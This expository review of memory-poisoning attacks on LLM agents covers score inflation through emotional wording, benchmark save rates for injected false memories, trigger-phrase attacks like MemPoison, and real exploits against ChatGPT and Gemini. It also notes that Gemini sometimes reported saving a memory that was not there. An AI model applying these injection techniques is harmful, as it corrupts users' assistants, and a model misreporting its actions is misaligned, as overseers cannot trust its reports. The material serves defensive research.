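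The textbook is also unclear about what the bias does. In one passage, negative memories get higher importance ratings when they are written, while in another the only change is the valence term in the retrieval score. Higher importance ratings would make Dolores reflect sooner and more often on bad experiences, but an extra term in the retrieval score would not affect the count towards 150.

### A worked example

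Suppose a travel assistant uses the original formula with equal weights, and the importance ratings in its memory store run from 1 to 9. Rescaling turns a rating of 3 into (3 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.25 and a rating of 9 into 1. The store contains a true note that an airline has added a flight to Lisbon and a false one that the same airline has collapsed. The true note is newer and closer to the user's question about flights.

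| Memory | Recency | Relevance | Importance | Valence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True note, rated 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.25 | none | 1.95 |
| False note in neutral words, rated 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | none | 1.45 |
| False note in dramatic words, rated 9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | none | 2.20 |
| The same dramatic note under NEVER, on an unrelated question | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.80 |

The false note loses by half a point when worded neutrally but wins by a quarter of a point when worded dramatically, although it is no newer, no more relevant and no better supported. A mild exaggeration would not be enough, because the false note needs a rating of at least 8 to win. If the developer halved the weight on importance, the true note would win again, by 1.825 to 1.70.

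The last row of the table adds the valence term and changes the user's question to a request for a dinner recipe. The store contains a plain note that the user dislikes mushrooms, which scores 1.95, the same as the true note about Lisbon. The memory of the airline's collapse has a relevance of zero, which after rescaling means it is the least relevant memory in the store. It still ranks first, with 2.80. Without the valence term it would have scored 1.60 and ranked below the note about mushrooms.

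Two features of the original formula could increase the false note's advantage over time. Recency depends on when the software last retrieved a memory, so each retrieval makes the false note count as recent again. The rescaling also makes a note's importance relative to that of other notes. If the highest rating was 5 before the false note arrived with a 9, every true note rated 3 would drop from 0.5 to 0.25.

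A poisoned memory can do harm without ranking first, and may do none even if it does. The software retrieves as many top-ranked memories as will fit, so with enough room the model would receive both notes about the airline and might detect that they conflict. Inflating a memory's score helps an attacker most when the system retrieves only a few memories from a large store.

### Inflating a score through wording

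The example suggests a simple attack. The attacker leaves the false claim as it is and words it so that a model will give it a higher score. This requires no access to the store or the formula and no hidden command. Three conditions have to hold:

- The system uses a stored rating of importance or emotion when it retrieves memories.
- A model produces that rating from the memory's text.
- The wording that raises the rating is still there when the model reads the text.

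The last condition is easy to overlook. The simulated town's software stores what a character perceives nearly as it happened, but most assistants have a memory writer that condenses what it reads. If the writer reduces a harrowing page to a short note that the airline has stopped flying, and the model then rates the note, the page's drama has no further effect. If the model rates the page before the writer condenses it, the note could keep a high rating that its text doesn't explain.

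The most effective wording for an attack would depend on what the developer asks the model to rate. An account of stranded families should score well for poignancy, while an official-sounding notice that demands action might score better for importance to future tasks, even if it contains no emotion. A high score alone therefore can't show that an attack worked through emotion.

The attack does not apply to agents that retrieve by similarity alone or load every memory into context, because they have no importance or valence term to inflate.

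### Designs that check the topic first

In NEVER, a strong enough emotion can make up for a complete lack of relevance. *PsychoAgent* avoids this by ranking memories in two stages. It keeps a factual record and an emotional interpretation of each significant event, and gives the interpretation a salience value between 0 and 1. When the agent has to act, the system finds the 30 emotional memories closest in meaning to the current situation, then keeps the 10 with the highest salience. It adds 10 factual memories chosen by similarity alone.

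If the store is large, an upsetting memory of a missed wedding would therefore probably not reach the agent during a conversation about recipes. This protection is weaker against a planned attack, because an attacker who falsely claims that an airline has collapsed can expect the claim to be relevant whenever the user asks about flights. Once the claim is among the 30, only its salience matters.

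The test of this design used three invented conflicts, about an unpaid household bill, a stolen idea at work and a friend's betrayal. Each had 36 emotional memories, ten of which the researchers had marked in advance as critical. The two-stage system retrieved 93.3% of the critical memories on average. A version with the same two stores that ranked only by similarity retrieved 50%, and a version with a single store retrieved 66.7%. With just three scenarios, no difference between any two systems was statistically significant.

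The test materials also largely determined the result. The researchers set the salience values by hand, so no model had to judge salience from text. In the scenario about the bill, every critical memory had a salience of at least 0.82 and no other memory had more than 0.78. Any critical memory among the first 30 was therefore certain to be in the final ten, and the first 30 included most of the 36 memories. The experiment confirms that the ranking rule works as designed when the salience values are right. The researchers write that the system should fail when the values are noisy or biased, which is the situation an attacker would try to create.

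Retrieving more of the critical memories did not clearly change what the agent did. Five people rated 27 responses without knowing which system had produced them, and the differences between systems were not significant. Each prompt already described the conflict, so all three systems could respond sensibly without much help from memory.

Other systems search by the kind of emotion instead of its strength. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to give AI systems emotion-like states, describes one called Self-Reflective Emotional RAG (retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model retrieved text to work from). The system stores two embeddings for each memory, one for meaning and one for emotion, and splits a user's question into parts that it can search by either or both. According to the survey, this raised accuracy from 0.375 to 0.500 on a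 benchmark that measures how well a model plays a character's personality, not how well it remembers facts.

Emotional similarity alone is a poor way to find a particular memory. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, built a store of 8,030 short experiences, each labelled with one of 11 emotions, and wrote 1,103 questions about specific ones. Searching by emotional similarity found the right experience for only 4.44% of the questions, compared with 71.62% when searching by factual content. Adding the two similarities together raised the figure to 72.17%, a gain of six questions over factual search alone.

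The emotional search found an experience with the right emotion for 28.65% of the questions, but most of these were the wrong experience. For example, a question about the joy of winning an award might retrieve a memory of the joy of passing a test. Xie and colleagues tested ordinary recall, not attacks, but their results suggest that an attacker could not reliably get a false claim retrieved by matching the mood of a future question. A high intensity score gives a claim an advantage in every search, whatever the user's mood.

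*Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* is a company's technical report on a system that detects emotion in text, speech and video. This system gives intensity the largest role. Each emotional memory has five fields: the emotion, the source and its reliability, the context, the intensity and the time. The intensity weight affects how strongly the system retains the memory, how early a search returns it and how well it resists being forgotten. Inflating this weight would give a false memory all three advantages.

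The reliability field concerns signal quality, such as whether a recording is noisy or a face is partly hidden, so it doesn't guard against this. A clear recording of a false statement would still score well. The report's accuracy figures, 78.8% and 66.7% on two public datasets, measure how well the system recognises emotions, not how well it keeps true memories. A system that correctly recognised the distress in an invented story might keep the story longer because of it.

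### Scores that leave emotion out

An importance score does not have to include emotion. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, designed a system called A-MAC that scores each candidate memory m before saving it. It therefore acts on the injection rate, while the formulas above act mainly on retrieval:

S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1.

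- U is utility, a language model's estimate of how useful the information will be later.
- C is confidence, the overlap in wording between the candidate and the conversation it came from.
- N is novelty, which is high when nothing in the store has a similar meaning.
- R is recency, which halves about every 69 hours.
- T is the content type. Simple rules favour lasting information, such as preferences and facts about who the user is, over temporary states.

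A-MAC learns the weights and a cut-off from example conversations and saves any candidate that reaches the cut-off. In a test on 225 candidates, it saved 97.2% of the memories it should have, but only 41.7% of what it saved belonged in memory. This gives an F1 score of 0.583, compared with 0.541 for the best competing method. Removing content type lowered the score the most, to 0.476, while removing any other term lowered it by less than 0.03.

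Zhang and colleagues give temporary emotional states as an example of what an agent can forget. A-MAC might therefore discard a note that the user was upset on Tuesday, which an emotion-weighted system might keep. But A-MAC might still store a false claim told in distressing terms, such as a report that an airline has collapsed, because the claim is about the world and not about someone's mood.

The airline story could score well on several of the terms. It is recent and new to the store, and a model could easily judge it useful, especially if the page presented it as something travellers must act on. The confidence term might not help, because it measures overlap in wording, not truth. Zhang and colleagues included it to catch details that a language model had made up, which have no match in the conversation. A sentence copied from a false web page matches that page perfectly, so if the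 system counts the page as part of the conversation, the false claim gets the highest confidence score.

A high-scoring candidate can also change existing memories. When a candidate closely resembles a stored memory but differs in content, A-MAC compares their scores and, if the candidate's is higher, replaces the old memory with a merged version. A false claim that scored well for utility and novelty could therefore overwrite part of a true one.

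A score could also be based on surprise. *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (Jeong, 2026) adds a gate modelled on the amygdala to a small neural network. The gate compares the strength of the current signal with a running average. The network writes to its memory at half strength when the two are equal, and more strongly when the signal is above average. The memory consists of grids of numbers, and the tests covered only arbitrary pairs of symbols and simple arithmetic, so the results are weak evidence about agents that store text.

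The principle could still apply to text-based agents. If such an agent judged surprise against its recent input, one startling sentence would stand out more on a dull page than on an alarming one. A surprise gate would also favour a false claim because it contradicted everything the agent had read, even though such a contradiction is normally a reason to doubt a claim.

### What the tests have measured

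The attack works only if a model rates the same false claim higher when it is worded more dramatically. The experiments on these scoring systems did not measure whether models do this. Park and colleagues evaluated whether their characters behaved believably, van Duijn and colleagues built the bias in by hand, and the *PsychoAgent* test used fixed salience values.

A model asked how poignant a memory is would plausibly rate a more poignant account higher, since that follows its instructions. But a capable model might ignore the wording and rate the event. It would then give an airline's collapse about the same score whether the account was dry or tearful, and the example's jump from 3 to 9 would be far too large.

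A direct test would need few resources. A researcher could write plain, distressing, joyful and official-sounding versions of several claims, keeping the facts the same across versions of each claim. They could then ask a model to rate each version many times and check how often differences in rating changed what the system retrieved. The joyful version would help distinguish the effect of arousal from that of negativity.

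The closest evidence concerns authority. *Memory Contagion* (2026) examined how a bias in stored experiences passes to an agent that later retrieves them. Some of the experiences had about twice the usual density of authoritative language, and others were longer than usual. The agent retrieved the authority-biased memories in 82% of cases and the length-biased ones in 78%.

These figures need a baseline, since retrieving biased memories in 82% of cases is unremarkable if they make up about 82% of the store. The "long" experiences averaged 298 words and the ordinary ones 290, so length probably didn't cause the agent to pick them. The 82% may also be due more to the number of biased memories than to their authoritative tone.

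Whether language models have emotional states that bias their memory is a separate question from how they respond to the emotional tone of a text. In people and other animals, good and bad feelings affect attention, memory, judgement and sensitivity to lost rewards. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviewed research on whether language models have internal states that work like such feelings, but none of the papers it reviewed tested the models for these effects.

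Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, created such an effect artificially in a small open model with about a billion parameters. Glover recorded the pattern of emotion-related activity inside the model as it read about an experience, then added part of that pattern back when the model met a similar situation. In a decision task, the model made good choices 80% of the time when it had both the stored emotion and a written summary of the experience. It made good choices 52% of the time with the summary alone and 22% with the emotion alone. The 22% result was not significantly different from the result with no memory.

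This shows that a developer could make stored emotion affect decisions, but not that ordinary agents work this way. If a system did store emotion like this, an attacker could produce the pattern through text the model reads, without needing direct access to the pattern itself.

In another of Glover's experiments, which is more relevant to today's agents, the model first read about being robbed, bitten by a dog and falling through a floor in a derelict district. It then continued a story set on a quiet, dark residential street. A second model, which did not know what the first had stored, rated how threatening each continuation was from 1 to 10. The average rating was 3.45 with no memory, 4.88 with only the stored emotion, 6.60 with only the written summary and 7.33 with both.

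The written summary had a larger effect than the stored emotion, and most persistent agents already keep written summaries. The summary in the experiment listed the injuries and also called the experiences frightening and painful, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the emotional words from that of the facts.

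## What makes an agent save injected content

In many memory writers, a language model decides what to store by applying a developer's plain-language description of what is worth keeping to whatever it reads. Dash and colleagues found that the instructions of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, amount to saving relevant or important information. For their experiments, Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed the instructions of several commercial assistants. The version based on ChatGPT discourages the model from saving trivial, redundant, short-lived or sensitive facts unless the user asks. The version adapted from Mem0 instead has a separate manager extract facts exhaustively, even those mentioned in passing.

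These policies sort information mainly by how useful it looks. The Mem0 rules forbid the manager from inventing facts or inferring things about the user that nobody said, but they don't protect against a false statement that appears in the conversation. The report that an airline has stopped flying fits all of these policies fairly well because it is relevant to a traveller, likely to matter again and easy to put in one sentence.

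An attacker can therefore write content that the policy favours, or content that the model mistakes for an order to save. In the second case, the policy hardly matters.

### What decides the content of a memory

An agent may save something because of an explicit instruction or a standing policy, or when it compacts a long history or completes a task. Dash and colleagues call these write channels, and for each they identify what determines the memory's content and how an attacker can interfere.

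- With an explicit instruction, the instruction itself decides. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one continuous sequence of text, without a firm boundary between orders and reading matter. A sentence on the page that resembles a request to save can therefore work as one.
- With a standing policy, the model judges whether the content fits, but it cannot reliably tell which source in its context a statement came from.
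- In compaction, the model summarises what seems important, usually without any instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. An attacker can also affect the timing, because a long enough page may fill the context and start compaction while the hostile text is still there.
- After a completed task, the model decides whether the steps it took are worth saving as a procedure. If a hostile document added a step, the saved procedure includes that step.

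There is typically no check between the decision to save something and the save itself.

Dash and colleagues ran a benchmark of 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent, to measure how often each kind of attack gets into memory. Each case places hostile text in material the agent handles during an ordinary task, such as an email, a file or a calendar entry. A language model then judges whether the memory store contains the attacker's message in any wording.

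| Attack | Saved by OpenClaw | Saved by Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| A direct order to save | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| An order that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreement | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| A claim repeated across several inputs before compaction | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| A false fact that fits the saving policy | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| A false record of a past task that went well | 31.67% | 73.33% |
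| A hostile step in a task that becomes a procedure | not applicable | 58.33% |

Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference between them must come from their software and instructions. Hermes has a more permissive saving policy, and its memory reaches the compaction threshold after only 2,200 characters.

The false fact that fits the policy is the closest match to the airline story because it contains no command. OpenClaw saved such facts in about one of every twelve attempts, and Hermes in nearly two of every three. Whether an attacker needs a hidden command seems to depend heavily on how readily the agent saves content.

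Dash and colleagues call the repeated-claim attack "salience-driven", but the salience comes from repeating a claim, either verbatim or in different words, not from emotion. Repeated claims got into memory much more often than single false facts on OpenClaw, and somewhat more often on Hermes. Repetition may not be the whole reason, because the repeated claims went through compaction while the single facts went through the standing policy.

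These rates may underestimate those in real use. In the email, Slack and web browsing cases, the benchmark put the hostile text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted, but a real web page carries no such label. The rates also may not hold for other models, because only one was tested and models differ greatly in what they will save.

### Seven hundred documents and six models

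Pulipaka and colleagues covered more models. They assembled 700 pairs, each with an innocent document and a false memory about the user that the attacker wants stored. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, patents and computer code. The false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personality in 500 pairs, and how the agent should use tools or carry out tasks in the other 200.

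The researchers used one text template for the attack, which could hold any of the false memories. The text was written to look like the user's own words, added after the end of the document, and asked the assistant to save the claim. For comparison, the researchers also tried an earlier attack that puts the claim in a fake customer review attributed to the user.

They tested both common designs: a memory tool that the assistant's own model uses, and a separate memory manager based on Mem0. The table gives the share of attempts in which the reusable text got the intended claim into memory.

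| Model | Preferences, own tool | Preferences, separate manager | Agent actions, own tool | Agent actions, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

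With the assistant's own tool and false preferences, the fake review worked in under 5% of attempts on the two GPT models and never on Claude, but in 62% to 79% of attempts on the other three models. A low success rate for one attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe from a better attack.

The separate manager saved fewer false claims for every model because, in this setup, it reads only the user's request and the assistant's reply, not the document. A claim can therefore reach it only if the assistant repeats it. These tests used a different text, written to make the assistant acknowledge the claim in its answer. On five of the six models, this text got more than half of the false preferences into memory.

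The kind of claim mattered too. Commercial claims, such as a preference for some brand, and instructions that sabotage the user's work were among the easiest to plant. Invented personal attributes and instructions to leak data were harder. Brand preferences are mundane, so a false claim does not have to be dramatic to be saved. When attacks on Claude failed, it was often because the model openly refused to save the claim, whereas other models more often ignored the hostile text without mentioning it.

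The surrounding document made little difference to how many claims the models saved. When the researchers put the same English attack text into 200 documents in 20 other languages, the models with their own memory tool saved between 66.0% and 99.5% of the claims, about as many as from English documents.

### Urgent wording and plain requests

Since the attack text came from an automated search, Pulipaka and colleagues examined the effect of wording in a separate test, with no defences switched on. They wrote the request in five ways:

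- a direct request to save the claim to memory
- an urgent command, with words that stress importance and obligation
- a conversational request to remember it
- a very short request to note it
- an indirect remark that mentions the claim without asking for anything

The researchers combined each of the five wordings with four arrangements of the text around it, with or without a marker that signals the end of the document and with or without a closing line that sends the assistant back to its task. They tried each of the resulting 20 versions on 30 pairs of a document and a false claim with three models, 1,800 attempts in all. Half of the claims concerned the user and half concerned changes to the agent's configuration.

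| Wording | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to save | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgent command | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
| Conversational request | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
| Very short request | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Indirect remark | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The wording of the request affected whether models saved injected content far more than the arrangement of the text around it, such as a fake end to the document. Kimi saved 94.2% of the claims that came with an urgent command and 3.3% of those that came in an indirect remark. Changing the arrangement moved the average save rate by less than five percentage points on any model.

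The plain request to save worked as well as the urgent command on Kimi and GPT-5.4, and better on Claude Haiku, so those two figures don't show that urgency gets a claim saved. The urgent version also contained a command, which appears to be what worked. On Claude Haiku, the urgent wording got 17 of 120 claims into memory and the plain request got 29. Pressure might lead the model to treat the text as suspicious, but the difference could also be chance, because all 120 attempts reused the same 30 pairs.

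On Kimi and GPT-5.4, the test could hardly have detected a benefit from urgency, because a plain request already succeeded in 96% or 98% of attempts. Any effect would be easier to see with the indirect remark, which rarely got anything saved. The researchers did not try an urgent or distressing version of that remark, and none of the five wordings was designed to be emotional.

The page in the airline example describes stranded families and a missed wedding but does not ask the assistant to remember anything, so it belongs with the indirect remarks. The wording test gives no reason to think that the distress would help get the story saved, but it does not rule that out.

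Plain statements can still be harmful, despite the low rates for indirect remarks. Hermes saved 64.5% of the false facts in Dash and colleagues' benchmark without any command to do so. The claims in Pulipaka and colleagues' test were about the user or the agent's settings, and a model may reasonably avoid saving a stray remark in a document as a fact about its user. A statement about the world fits more naturally in a document, and an agent with a permissive saving policy may keep it.

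### The same model with different instructions

How readily a model saves false claims also depends on the system around it. Pulipaka and colleagues ran each of three models in three setups built to resemble ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The setups differed in the developer's instructions, the memory tool, where old memories appear in the context and how the model receives a document. The researchers tested each combination against the same 100 attacks.

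| Model | ChatGPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false claim in the ChatGPT-style setup and almost none in the other two. The Claude-style instructions, unlike the ChatGPT-style ones, warn the model that memories may be malicious. This warning may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 saved even fewer false claims in the Gemini-style setup. The attack text also refers to memory by the name used in the ChatGPT-style setup, so it may have suited that setup better. The researchers changed everything at once, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

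Some of the difference comes from the models themselves. In the ChatGPT-style setup, Claude saved 98% of the false preferences but only 56% of the claims about agent actions, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini saved at least 94% of both. Claude and Gemini were 44 percentage points apart overall in their own setups but 21 points apart in the ChatGPT-style setup, which suggests that about half of Claude's advantage came from its own setup.

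A statement such as "GPT-5.5 saves 97% of planted claims" is incomplete without the setup. Any future result about emotion would also be incomplete without it, since an effect that appears under one set of instructions could disappear under another.

### Where the model's attention goes

People under emotional arousal attend more to some details than to others. Language models have a mechanism also called attention, but it is a calculation, not a mental state. For each piece of output it produces, a model gives different weights to different parts of the text in its context. Researchers with access to the model's internals can read these weights directly.

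Pulipaka and colleagues measured how much attention six smaller, downloadable models paid to the hostile text. These were not the six models in the main experiment. They used 125 examples and placed the hostile text either at the end of the document or at a random point inside it. In the five models that ever saved the claim, the hostile text generally received more attention when the attack succeeded than when it failed. With the text at the end, the difference was 60% for Gemma-4-26B and 75% for Qwen-3.6-35B. For the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, it was too small to show in the rounded figures.

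The sixth model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the hostile text about as much attention as Gemma-4-26B did in its failed cases, but never saved a claim. The researchers conclude that attention is necessary but not enough for an attack to succeed, and that the model must also mistake the text for a genuine instruction.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that a model saving a claim has to draw on the text containing it to copy it out. The researchers averaged attention over everything the model wrote, including this copying, so high attention could be a result of the decision to save as well as a cause. The analysis also doesn't show what kind of wording attracts attention, because it compared successful attacks with failed ones, not alarming attacks with calm ones.

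### Attaching a false claim to something worth keeping

Attackers can combine a false claim with content the memory writer already tends to save, without pretending that the user asked for anything. This idea predates today's assistants. In *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested it on BlenderBot 2, a Facebook chatbot that could remember past conversations. A small model decided which messages to remember and summarised them. It was trained on friendly conversations between strangers, so it mostly saved personal details such as hobbies and favourite foods.

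Atkins and colleagues gave this model 7,178 statements from a collection of tweets and headlines about COVID-19, some true and some false. The model created a memory for 5.27% of them. When they put a remark about a favourite ice cream in front of each statement, it created one for 93.22%. They did not check what those memories contained, and some may have recorded only the ice cream. In a second experiment, they combined 15 false claims, mostly conspiracy theories, with 10 personal statements and checked the resulting memories. The false claim was saved in 114 of 150 cases.

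Relevance clearly mattered more than alarm here. The COVID-19 collection included a report of officials planning to kill 20,000 people, but few of its statements led the agent to save a memory on their own. Among the personal statements, the saddest, about a wife who no longer likes the speaker, got 10 of the 15 false claims saved, while one about a favourite beer got 14 saved. This is only a weak hint about the effect of emotion, because the experiment was not designed to compare emotions and, with 15 attempts each, the difference may mean little.

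Many later memory writers split a conversation into separate facts, then filter and reword them. An unrelated remark placed in front of a false claim might then be stored separately from the claim, or dropped. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) examines how an attack can survive this process. The attacker wants the false claim to have no effect until a particular phrase appears in a later conversation, so the attack works only if the memory writer stores the claim and the phrase together.

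Earlier attacks placed the phrase and the claim side by side. Wang and colleagues found that memory writers dropped the phrase as noise, stored it in a separate note or reworded it so that it no longer matched. Their own attack puts the phrase and the claim into one sentence in which neither makes sense without the other, so that the whole resembles a single fact. It also makes the phrase look like a name, because models that summarise text usually copy names exactly.

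On Mem0, the first change, adding the connecting sentence, raised the share of attempts in which both the phrase and the claim got into memory from 49–58% to 94–98%, depending on whether the agent dealt with personal, medical or financial matters. When the phrase no longer had to resemble a name, the rate fell to 82–92%. Across three memory systems and all three kinds of agent, the full attack got both into memory in at least 91% of attempts.

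Wang and colleagues also presented the false claim by itself, with no special phrase, which is closer to planting a simple belief. The three memory systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts. The attack's techniques were all aimed at preserving the phrase, whereas the systems readily stored the false claim because it already looked like a fact. However, the text arrived in a conversation with the agent, which may have made the systems more likely to store it than a line on a web page.

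Wang and colleagues then attacked Hermes, where the same model answers the user and decides what to save. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as a personal preference. Four models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, saved it every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved it in 88% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 20%.

In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 only wrote the answers while a separate memory system did the saving, and 92% of the attacks got into memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's safety training helps more when the model itself decides what to store. The two experiments also used different agents and different claims, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Pulipaka and colleagues' results for a separate manager that received only the user's request and the assistant's reply. Few false claims got past Claude in that setup. A cautious assistant doesn't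 provide this protection when a separate manager reads the hostile text directly.

### What emotional prompts do to models in general

If emotional wording strongly affected language models in general, it would probably also affect what they save. Evidence from other tasks suggests that its effects are usually small. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests, without changing the questions. The tests covered subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and social situations.

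Adding an emotional sentence barely changed accuracy in most cases. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, solved 94.97% of a set of school mathematics problems without one, and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one. On medical exam questions, moderate and extreme statements of each emotion had little more effect than mild ones. Sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by a model.

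The effect of emotional wording varied more on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. A model trained to choose a suitable emotion for each question produced more consistent gains than any fixed emotion.

Deciding whether a story is worth remembering is a matter of judgement, unlike solving a mathematics problem, which has one right answer even if the question is asked in a frightened tone. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which emotionally charged descriptions led models to impose harsher punishments, so emotion may sway judgements more easily. In their own experiments, the emotion was the user's and concerned the question, whereas in a memory attack it would be part of the false claim.

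They also tried rewording the mathematics problems instead of adding a sentence, and accuracy fell much further. In the versions meant to convey surprise, it fell by about 7 to 8 percentage points on each of four models. Rewording a text can evidently matter more than the emotion it is meant to add. A researcher who tests this directly by rewriting a dry report about an airline as a distressing one would therefore need a third version, reworded just as heavily but still calm.

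### Attempts on real assistants

The best-known demonstration on a commercial product dates from May 2024, soon after ChatGPT gained its memory feature. The security researcher Johann Rehberger describes it in *ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger put instructions in a Google document, and ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a memory when a user asked about the document. Text in an uploaded image also worked. A single attack could add dozens of false memories or delete all the real ones.

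The planted facts were implausible. *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier, 2024) reports that they included claims that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat. ChatGPT stored them because the document contained instructions to do so, apparently without considering whether they were plausible or useful.

Web pages were harder to use for this attack. ChatGPT read Rehberger's page but at first refused to use its memory tool, and he got around this only some of the time. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. In September 2024, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* described a more serious version, in which a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made the Mac application send every later conversation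 to the attacker. OpenAI blocked that way of leaking data, but at the time a web page or document could still create false memories.

Techzine reports that Google and other developers restricted changes to long-term memory after the ChatGPT demonstration, but Dash and colleagues list a 2025 demonstration by Rehberger against Google's Gemini among real incidents. Tenable's security advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how researchers planted memories through comments on blogs and news sites, so the attacker did not need to control the site. ChatGPT read web pages through a separate model that had no access to the user's memories, presumably as a precaution, but this did not prevent the attack.

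Pulipaka and colleagues also tested their attack on the public websites of four AI products, using 25 cases for each. It planted the intended memory in 24 cases on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude, 22 on Kimi and 16 on Gemini. Because they chose attacks that had already worked in their own test system, these figures show that the test system was realistic but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed. Gemini sometimes reported that it had saved a memory when none was visible in the user's settings.

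These were all demonstrations by researchers, but companies have also begun to try the technique on the public. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to plant promotional memories. They came from 31 companies in fields such as finance, health and law, including one that sold security products. Most of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Free software tools generate such buttons, which may explain why so many unrelated companies used the same technique.

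Every prompt contained some instruction to make the effect last. The examples that Microsoft published combine a request to remember the company with a claim that it is trustworthy, authoritative or the best in its field. None of them uses frightening or upsetting language. Microsoft counted attempts, not stored memories, and success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

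## How stored claims lose their source and gain confidence

The wording of a stored note affects what an agent does with it months later. A travel assistant has a reason to check a note saying that an anonymous commenter had heard an airline might have stopped flying. It would have no such reason if the note said only that the airline has stopped flying, though both notes could come from the same web page. People also often remember a claim but forget who made it.

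### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposes that people work out where a memory came from as they remember it, because memories do not carry a label naming their origin. In this process, called source monitoring, people use qualities of the memory, such as how much sensory detail it has, and what else they know. For example, someone who remembers talking to a person they have never met can conclude that they imagined the conversation. How carefully people judge also depends on their goals, so a witness in court should take more care over the origin of a memory than someone passing on gossip.

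The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples, such as deciding whether one took a pill or only thought about taking it, or whether a story about an alien invasion appeared in a tabloid or a news magazine. Mistakes can be trivial, like telling a joke to the person it came from, or serious, as when a witness remembers seeing a knife they only heard about. This kind of confusion is one explanation of the misinformation effect.

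An agent's note is a line of text, without the sights or sounds that can help a person remember where a claim came from. If the memory writer left out the source, the model has to guess it and may well be wrong. For example, most of what a travel assistant stores comes from its user, so it could easily mistake a note without a source for something the user said.

### The sleeper effect

Losing track of a source does the most harm when the source was a reason for doubt. The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people discounted at first, for example because they distrusted its author. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) tested it on students in a Yale history course. The students read four short articles, each with its source named at the end. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build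 an atomic submarine named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

Hovland and Weiss found that, straight after reading an article, students moved towards its position in a net 23% of cases (moves towards it minus moves away) when the source was trustworthy and 7% when it was untrustworthy. Four weeks later, the figures were about 12% and 14%. The students had learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source and forgot them at much the same rate, so the source's trustworthiness affected what they accepted but not what they knew. These results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. No group read the articles without a named source, so it is unclear how much of the original gap came from distrust of one source and how much from respect for the other.

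Among students who had initially disagreed with an untrustworthy source, 55% could still name it after four weeks, so forgetting the source cannot be the whole explanation. Hovland and Weiss proposed that the link between the claim and its source had weakened, so that students who thought about submarines no longer thought of *Pravda* unless something reminded them of it.

Later researchers disagreed about whether the effect was real. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. Over time, agreement with messages from credible sources fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, while agreement with messages that came with a reason for doubt rose by a very small 0.08. On average, then, people came to believe little of what they had first rejected, but doubtful messages did not lose influence as trusted ones did.

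For the rise to be larger, the message had to be persuasive in itself, and the reason for doubt had to be strong enough to suppress its effect at first. The rise was also larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt only afterwards. The order probably matters because readers who know from the start that a source is unreliable may pay little attention to its arguments, and so have little to be persuaded by later.

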